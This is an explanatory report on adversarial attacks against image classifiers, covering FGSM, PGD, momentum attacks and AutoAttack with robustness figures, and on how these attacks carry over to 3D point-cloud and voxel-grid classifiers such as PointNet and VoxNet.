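# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how they carry over to 3D point clouds and voxel grids

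## What adversarial examples are, and how 3D shapes are fed to a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. The textbook case involves an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network returns a different label. Malware detectors, speech recognisers and networks that classify 3D shapes face similar attacks. Beyond images, this report covers only 3D shapes.

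Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for a very small change to each one that would make the network label it "ostrich". The search worked on every image they tried. Over 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

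The words "on purpose" in the definition matter because a network can look very stable under random noise and still fail against an attacker who picks the direction of the change. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove the accuracy of a small network to zero with chosen changes of average size 0.058. Random noise about five times as large made the same network fail on only 5% of the digits. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

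### Goal, knowledge and budget

A classifier assigns the label C(x) to an original input x and C(x′) to the altered input x′. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distinguish two goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, so C(x′) only has to differ from the correct one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and needs C(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the class. For example, turning a cat into a dog may require a smaller change than turning it into a lorry. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran each attack against a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

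The classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. An attack has to make some wrong class more probable than the right one.

How an attacker does that depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which measure how much each class score would rise or fall if a given input value changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, mention a still more limited attacker, who has some input-output pairs but cannot submit anything. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, use "gray-box"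 for everything between white-box and black-box. Carlini and Wagner defend white-box access as the cautious assumption, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model on the black box's outputs, attack the substitute, and try the result on the original.

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest perturbation that the rules of the experiment allow. "Largest" needs a measure. Most image work uses one of the L<sub>p</sub> norms, which for general p have the form

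‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> = (Σ |δ<sub>i</sub>|<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

where i runs over the values in the input. Three of them matter here:

- The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. (The formula does not literally cover p = 0; the name is a convention.)
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

For a greyscale image with four pixels, the perturbation δ = (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.32, and an L∞ norm of 0.3.

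On real images, the norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. If an attacker turns one pixel of a grey image from black to white, the L0, L2 and L∞ norms all equal 1. If the attacker instead shifts every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness level, 1/255, the L∞ norm is only about 0.004, but the L2 norm is about 1.5. The second change is therefore larger under the L2 norm, even though nobody could see it. Changes of this kind are a real threat, as Carlini and Wagner showed by making Inception v3, a large image classifier, fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

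In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give a reason for preferring L∞ on images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. This argument depends on the precision of the file format, so it does not apply to every kind of 3D data. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three norms, decline to name a best one and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

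Once goal, knowledge and budget are fixed, a researcher can report a success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model then misclassifies as the attacker intended. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) takes the common approach of holding the distance constant and counting how many examples at that distance fool the network. Other papers let the distance vary and report how much change the attack needed. A success rate without a budget means very little, since an attacker with no limit could replace a cat photograph with a dog photograph. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, a fifth of the inputs count as successful untargeted examples without any change, so it helps to check whether an experiment started only from inputs that the model classified correctly.

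### Images, point clouds and voxel grids

These definitions all assume that an input is a list of numbers, which the attacker changes slightly. This describes images fairly well. A greyscale image of h × w pixels is a list of hw values between 0 and 1, a colour image has three times as many, and each value's position in the list determines its position in the image. Convolutional networks depend on this fixed layout because they slide small filters over the grid and combine each pixel with neighbours at the same offsets.

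A 3D object usually starts as a mesh of triangles in a design program or as the output of a scanner, and it has to be converted before a network can process it. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha and colleagues, 2018) shows the same object in several forms side by side, including a cloud of 2,048 points and a grid of 30 × 30 × 30 cells.

A point cloud is a set of coordinates (x, y, z), usually sampled from the object's surface. Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce data in roughly this form. The set has no order, so n points can be listed in n! ways that all describe the same shape, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska note. The number of points also varies between objects and between scans. Because the coordinates are continuous, an attacker can move a point by as little as they like, much as they could change a pixel's value slightly. They can also add or delete points,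 which has no equivalent in images because an image with a missing pixel is not valid.

A voxel grid is a cube divided into cells, each marked full or empty. *3D ShapeNets* (2014), an early deep network for shapes, modelled an object as binary variables on such a grid. *A survey on Deep Learning Advances on Different 3D Data Representations* (2018) gives the network's input size as 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000 cells. Like an image, the grid has a fixed size and each cell has fixed neighbours, so convolution works on it with one more dimension. But any detail smaller than a cell is lost, and halving the cell width to capture finer detail multiplies the number of cells by eight.

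Some voxel networks take values other than 0 and 1. In *VoxNet*, Maturana and Scherer (2015) tried three ways to fill the cells from scanner data. One keeps a running estimate of the odds that a cell is occupied, one stores the probability that the cell would block a laser beam, and the simplest writes a 1 if any beam hit the cell and a 0 otherwise. The simplest method doesn't distinguish space that the scanner found empty from space it never reached, and Maturana and Scherer were surprised at how well it worked.

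| | Image | Point cloud | Voxel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | brightness of a pixel | position of a point | occupancy of a cell |
| Order of entries | fixed | irrelevant | fixed |
| Number of entries | fixed | variable | fixed |
| Values | nearly continuous, 0 to 1 | continuous | usually 0 or 1 |
| Common size | 224 × 224 pixels | 1,024 or 2,048 points | 30³ or 32³ cells |
| Smallest possible change | one brightness level | any distance | full to empty, or the reverse |

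The norms work less well for the binary grid in the last row. Flipping k cells gives an L0 norm of k and an L2 norm of √k, but the L∞ norm is 1 whether the attacker flips one cell or all 27,000. An L∞ budget therefore forbids every change if it is below 1 and allows any change otherwise. The file-format argument for L∞ also fails, because the smallest change the format can record is also the largest.

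Norms are easier to apply to point clouds. If the attacker only moves points, each original point has a partner in the altered cloud, and all three norms can be applied to the list of displacements. Naderi and Bajić use the L0 norm to count moved points. Without the pairing, a naive comparison of two lists containing the same points in different orders would give a large distance, even though the shapes are identical. When the attacker adds or removes points, the pairing is lost, so researchers use distances between whole sets, such as the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances.

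Wicker and Kwiatkowska object to using L2 and L∞ to measure changes to either voxel grids or point clouds. They argue that a small change to every entry in a voxel grid gives every empty cell a slight chance of containing something, which is unrealistic. In a point cloud, moving every point in a different direction can destroy the structure that makes the shape recognisable. They prefer to count how many cells or points change. The voxel argument seems right. The point cloud argument depends, as they concede, on the size of the allowed change, ε, since a shift smaller than the scanner's noise would hardly damage the shape.

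### PointNet and its critical points

The missing order was the main obstacle to feeding point clouds to a network directly. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, tried the obvious approaches first. An ordinary network that took the coordinates as one long list reached 24.2% accuracy on a benchmark of 40 object classes. Sorting the points beforehand raised this to 45.0%. Sorting cannot fully solve the problem, because no way of lining up points from 3D space keeps near neighbours near each other in the line, so a tiny movement can reshuffle the list. Their own design reached 87.1% in the same comparison. It has three steps:

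1. A small network h takes the coordinates of one point and returns a vector of features, 1,024 numbers in the standard version. Every point goes through the same h, separately from all the others.
2. For each of the 1,024 feature channels, the network takes the maximum over all points. The result is one vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole cloud, however many points it has.
3. A second network γ turns this vector into class scores.

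For a cloud X = {x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>} the whole computation is

f(X) = γ( max<sub>i</sub> h(x<sub>i</sub>) )

with the maximum taken separately in each channel. A maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, so neither does f.

A small case shows what the maximum does to the points. Let the cloud have three points and let h return only two channels:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
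|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 (from A) | 0.7 (from B) |

The classifier γ receives only (0.9, 0.7). A supplies the first number and B the second, so A and B are the critical points. Deleting C leaves the output unchanged. So does moving C slightly, so that its features become (0.5, 0.65), which means the gradient of the class scores with respect to C's position is zero. If B is deleted, however, C supplies the second number and γ receives (0.9, 0.6). C is then critical, and the label may change. C also becomes critical if it moves far enough to raise its second feature above 0.7.

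Qi and colleagues prove more generally that the output stays the same as long as the critical points remain and no added point has a feature above the existing maximum in any channel. There are at most as many critical points as channels, but their standard cloud has 1,024 points and their standard network has 1,024 channels, so in principle every point could be critical. In practice far fewer seem to be. In their pictures the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton, and deleting half of the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

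They took this as evidence that PointNet is robust. Wicker and Kwiatkowska drew the opposite conclusion, because random deletion mostly removes points that do not matter, while an attacker can target the ones that do. The MNIST digits showed the same gap between noise and attack, but here the mechanism is easy to see. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also extended the idea of critical points to voxel networks by defining an element as critical if removing it changes the pooled features.

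The full PointNet adds two alignment networks, each of which computes a matrix from the whole cloud and applies it to every point or feature vector. They raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. But a point that supplies no maximum in the main network can still affect the output through these matrices, so the account above is exact only for the basic design.

### The other networks, and ModelNet40

Three more networks appear often in the attack literature. PointNet++ (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) picks well-spread centre points, runs a small PointNet on the neighbourhood of each, and repeats this on the results, which captures local detail that the original misses. DGCNN, from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features from each linked pair, and updates the links at every layer to join points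 with similar features. In both, moving one point also changes the features of points around it, which cannot happen in basic PointNet. VoxNet (Maturana and Scherer), the standard voxel network, passes a 32 × 32 × 32 grid through two 3D convolution layers, a pooling layer and two fully connected layers.

Most experiments run on ModelNet40, part of the ModelNet collection released with 3D ShapeNets. It holds 12,311 computer-designed models of mostly man-made objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Because the originals are meshes, researchers can convert the same object into points or voxels and compare networks that take different inputs. On the test set, PointNet reached 89.2% accuracy, PointNet++ 90.7% from the same number of points, and VoxNet 85.9%. The shapes are clean and complete on all sides, but a scanner in a street records only the surfaces that face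 it, so an attack that works on ModelNet40 may not work against a real sensor.

### Carrying over and transferring

An attack method carries over from images to 3D data if it still works after being adapted to points or voxels. Su and colleagues took an iterative gradient procedure from image research and used the same update rule on point clouds and voxel grids, adding one step to keep voxel values between 0 and 1. The procedure ran on both, but this doesn't settle whether a cell with occupancy 0.1 still describes a shape.

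An attacker makes an example on one network, the source model, and then gives it to a different network, the victim model. If the victim also misclassifies it, the example transfers. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made on one small network fooled a similar network 20.3% of the time, but a network of a different type only 2.7% of the time.

An attack method can work perfectly on 3D data and still produce examples that fool only the model they were made to fool. Fooling a second model can be harder with 3D shapes than with images because the two models may take different kinds of input. Suppose an attacker shifts the points of a cloud by 0.01 to fool PointNet, then wants to fool VoxNet, which takes a voxel grid. The cloud fits in a sphere of radius 1, so a grid 32 cells across has cells about 0.06 wide. Most of the shifted points stay in their original cells, so converting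 the cloud to voxels removes much of the perturbation.

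## Image attacks that step along the gradient

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for every image they attacked, which was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a single gradient calculation. Most later gradient attacks repeat or refine that step.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training a classifier means changing its parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p<sub>y</sub>, where p<sub>y</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y for the image x. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

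Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that g<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the loss rises as input value i increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is then nearly linear:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ g<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>

The attacker cannot change the first term, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while no δ<sub>i</sub> exceeds ε in size. An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one pixel leaves just as much room to change the others. This means the attacker can choose each δ<sub>i</sub> on its own. The product g<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub> can be at most ε|g<sub>i</sub>|, and it reaches that maximum when δ<sub>i</sub> is +ε for a positive g<sub>i</sub> and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every value gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

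x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(x, y))

The step does not depend on the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it a lot. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Under an L2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker should make larger changes to the pixels that matter more. The best step is proportional to the gradient itself, δ = ε · g/‖g‖<sub>2</sub>. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

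A linear model with three inputs shows the difference. Suppose the score of a wrong class is 0.5x<sub>1</sub> − 1.0x<sub>2</sub> + 0.25x<sub>3</sub>, and the attacker wants to raise it with ε = 0.1. The gradient is the list of weights, (0.5, −1.0, 0.25).

| Step | Change to the inputs | Largest change (L∞) | Length (L2) | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
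| L2 step of the same length | (0.076, −0.151, 0.038) | 0.151 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| The L2 step, shrunk to fit ε | (0.05, −0.1, 0.025) | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.131 |

The L2 step raises the score more per unit of length, but it changes the second input by 0.151, which exceeds the L∞ budget. When scaled down to fit, it raises the score less than the sign step, which changes all three inputs by the full amount allowed.

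### Why many small changes add up

In the linear example, the sign step raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this is εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. In a linear model whose weights all have size 0.01, changing every value by one brightness level, 1/255, moves the score by about 5.9 if all the changes push the score the same way. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. This explains why networks that correctly classify images with random noise fail against much smaller chosen changes. The size of the effect depends on how the weights scale with the number of values, n. If the weights stay the same size as n grows, the effect of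 the chosen change grows in proportion to n, but if they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, it grows only in proportion to √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like linear models, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The linear account predicts that a crude one-step attack should work on a deep network, and FGSM did. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, it caused an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

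For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, because the loss always rises with the linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the linear formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate further from the original image.

### Many small steps instead of one

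The approximation works less well as the budget grows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. At the smallest budget they tried, 2 brightness levels out of 255, FGSM cut the network's accuracy roughly in half. Raising the budget to 32 levels made almost no further difference. Accuracy fell close to zero only at 128 levels, when people could not recognise the pictures either.

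Suppose the loss rises as one pixel goes from 100 to 105 and falls after that. With a budget of 16, FGSM sends the pixel to 116, well past the peak, where the loss may be lower than at the start. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Clip( x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(x<sub>t</sub>, y)) )

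Here x<sub>0</sub> is the original image and α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range 0 to 255, the Clip function resets it to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, so each pixel moved by one brightness level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. These are enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range, with a few left over.

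The iterative method beat FGSM for every budget below 48 levels, and its perturbations left the content of the picture intact, but it stopped improving at larger budgets. A targeted version worked better still, making the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack often just changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which could cause a dog to be labelled as an aeroplane.

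### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so it follows one path and can get stuck at one local maximum, a point where every small step lowers the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point inside the budget instead, and could repeat the attack from several such points. This is the attack that most papers now mean by projected gradient descent (PGD):

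x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π( x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(x<sub>t</sub>, y)) )

The projection Π moves its argument to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this is the clipping from the iterative method. For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.50 and ε = 0.03 may lie anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. If it starts at 0.52 and takes a step of 0.02, it reaches 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53. For an L2 budget, Π shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer unless one thinks of it as descending the negative loss.)

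An iterative attack that starts from the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T doesn't need clipping to stay within the budget, because the steps can never move a pixel by more than ε in total. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD does need clipping, since it starts away from the original image and doesn't limit the step size.

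To check how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points would be, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They could not rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss, because 100,000 starts is a tiny sample of a space with thousands of dimensions.

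Attacks that take many steps are stronger than those that take one, as tests on networks trained to resist attack show. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the network to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Similarly, a defended CIFAR-10 network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) scores 62.29% under FGSM and 53.92% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the robustness of either network by about 8 to 10 points.

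The gap can be far larger when the network has trained only on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, for large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. As *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains, one reason is that a network can lower its loss on one-step examples by making the linear approximation inaccurate. FGSM then steps in a useless direction, even though damaging perturbations still exist within the budget. This is a case of gradient masking, where the attack fails because the gradient is uninformative.

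How much this matters depends on the perturbation budget, as one would expect if the linear approximation is the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on noisy one-step examples with networks trained on 10-step PGD, using CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At 8/255, the one-step networks classify 22.68% of images correctly under strong attack, and the PGD networks 23.78%. At 32/255, the figures fall to 0.00% and 4.13%. Researchers still use one-step training because it saves so much time, but it remains unreliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest one-step setup collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10 until a safeguard was added.

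### Momentum, and examples that transfer

PGD measures how well a network withstands a white-box attacker, but taking more steps can make an example less likely to transfer to another model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less often than single-step ones.

Dong and colleagues compared this to underfitting and overfitting. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that is too crude for the source model, so it often fails there. The iterative method follows every local bend in the source model's loss and ends at a perturbation that depends on details other models don't share. Their remedy was momentum, a standard trick from training networks, in which each step follows a running total of past gradients:

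g<sub>t+1</sub> = μ · g<sub>t</sub> + ∇<sub>x</sub> J(x<sub>t</sub>, y) / ‖∇<sub>x</sub> J(x<sub>t</sub>, y)‖<sub>1</sub>

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(g<sub>t+1</sub>)

The total starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to each step. With μ = 0, the method reduces to the ordinary iterative one. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. For example, suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.3, then −0.1, then 0.2. The iterative method moves the pixel up, down and up again. With momentum, the running total is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the pixel moves up all three times despite the brief reversal in the source model's gradient.

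Dong and colleagues tested this on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers and three trained on adversarial examples from several models. The table gives the success rates of untargeted examples made on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception v3 (three-model training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
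| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

The momentum method keeps the full success rate on the source model and still transfers far better than FGSM. It did best in all 12 transfers between two different ordinary models. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says that stronger attacks typically transfer less. This describes the older methods fairly well, since FGSM beat the iterative method in 10 of those 12 transfers, but momentum is an exception.

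Against the defended models, momentum examples from a single source succeeded between 7.8% and 26.1% of the time. Dong and colleagues raised these rates by attacking several source models together, averaging their logits and following the gradient of the combined loss. An example that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they share with the victim model. They won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, with these methods. The models in these experiments are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

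### AutoAttack

By 2020, PGD was the standard way to test a defence, but many defences that passed the test failed later. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced part of these failures to PGD itself.

One fault of PGD is its fixed step size. The best value differs between models, and a poor choice makes the attack level off early, so that running more steps doesn't help. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) instead starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and adds a little momentum. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far, so the search gradually shifts from exploring the allowed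 range to refining the best point found.

The other fault is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class. If the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 5, with 10 for the correct class, that class has a probability of about 0.88 and the gradient is useful. If the designer multiplies all the logits by 100, every predicted label stays the same, but the leading class is now ahead by 200, so its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient rounds to 0. PGD then has no direction to step in, so the network looks robust even though it is as easy to fool as before.

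Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z<sub>y</sub> − max<sub>i≠y</sub> z<sub>i</sub>) / (z<sub>π1</sub> − z<sub>π3</sub>)

where z<sub>y</sub> is the logit of the correct class, and z<sub>π1</sub> and z<sub>π3</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and it still equals −0.4 after the multiplication by 100. It becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

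AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and reads only the output scores, so it needs no gradients.

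Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one model, where the two differed by 0.03 percentage points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and several newer defences that had been reported as stronger scored lower.

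Testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left one CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% accuracy, but APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0.00%. On another model, FAB fooled the network on no additional images, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

A defence is usually evaluated by its inventor, who has little incentive to spend weeks tuning an attack against it. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks removes most of the evaluator's freedom to choose and tune attacks, and makes scores from different papers comparable. It also takes about as much computing time as the evaluations it replaced. Croce and Hein called it a minimal test, well short of the strongest possible attack. A defence can still overfit to a known set of attacks, and an adaptive attack, designed for that defence, may find weaknesses that AutoAttack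 misses.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* on AutoAttack. They generally exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

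On models without masked gradients, the extra attacks now seem to add little. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the full set found nothing that the two APGD attacks had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested. But evaluators can only rule out masked gradients by trying attacks that don't depend on gradients, so leaving out Square Attack when testing a new kind of defence would be risky.

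### Robust accuracy in 2026

The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack also count as errors. The table combines the leaderboard's figures with averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 defended models from the same leaderboard.

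| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Average robust accuracy, all defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 46.69% |

Models without a defence score 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. In the first row, the attacks succeed on about 21% of the images that the best CIFAR-10 model would otherwise get right. Scores are higher in the second row mainly because the budget is smaller. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5.

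Progress on CIFAR-10 has been substantial since the 2017 network's 44.04%, but it seems to have slowed. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. A better model may exist, since the leaderboard only includes submitted ones. Small gaps at the top also deserve some caution, because Bunzel gives 75.28% for the second-place model and the leaderboard lists it at 73.10%.

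Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same or a similar design. Under the L∞ budgets, the defended models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the average drop was 17.5 points.

### What these attacks assume

The formulas above rely on four properties that images have and 3D shapes may lack.

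1. **A fixed grid.** The expression x + δ adds two lists entry by entry, and momentum adds the gradient from one step to the gradient from the next. Entry i must therefore refer to the same thing throughout. In a point cloud it does, as long as the attacker only moves points and keeps them in the same order in memory. A new point has no entry in x, so there is no gradient to say where it should go.

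2. **Continuous values.** A small step must lead to another valid input. If a voxel grid allows only full and empty cells, a step of 0.1 turns an empty cell into one that is a tenth full. Rounding then makes it empty again, and for any ε below 0.5 it undoes the whole attack. MNIST digits are nearly binary too, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues used this to justify their large budget of 0.25, since people can still read the digits. But their network accepted grey pixels, so nothing rounded the perturbation away.

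3. **A differentiable path from the input to the loss.** The gradient has to pass through every operation between the attacker's change and the loss, and it has to carry useful information when it arrives. In basic PointNet, FGSM leaves every non-critical point where it is, because the gradient there is zero and so is its sign. Converting points to voxels is worse, because a cell's value stays constant until a point crosses its boundary and then jumps. The gradient with respect to the point's position is therefore zero almost everywhere.

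4. **A norm that roughly tracks visibility.** A limit of a few brightness levels per pixel keeps a photograph looking nearly the same, so the attacker can use the whole budget everywhere. Applied to the coordinates of a point cloud, the same rule moves each point by ε along all three axes, provided none of its gradient entries is zero. Every such point travels a distance of ε√3 along one of eight diagonals, whichever way the surface faces. Points on a flat tabletop can end up above and below it, and how noticeable that is depends on how closely the points are spaced.

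## Image attacks that seek the smallest change or use no gradients

Sign-step attacks raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed budget ε. An attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This gives a distance for each image, from which a researcher can calculate the success rate for any budget. If three images need perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on two of them.

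### The original optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues set up their 2013 attack in this way. For an image x with n values and a target class t, the attacker has to solve

minimise ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub> subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]<sup>n</sup>

The second condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. The first is awkward for an optimiser, because the label stays constant as the image changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

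minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]<sup>n</sup>

The loss is low when the network assigns the image to class t. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for several values of c to look for the smallest perturbation that produced the target label. They used a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, that accepts limits on each variable.

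This would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the distance found is only an upper bound on the minimum.

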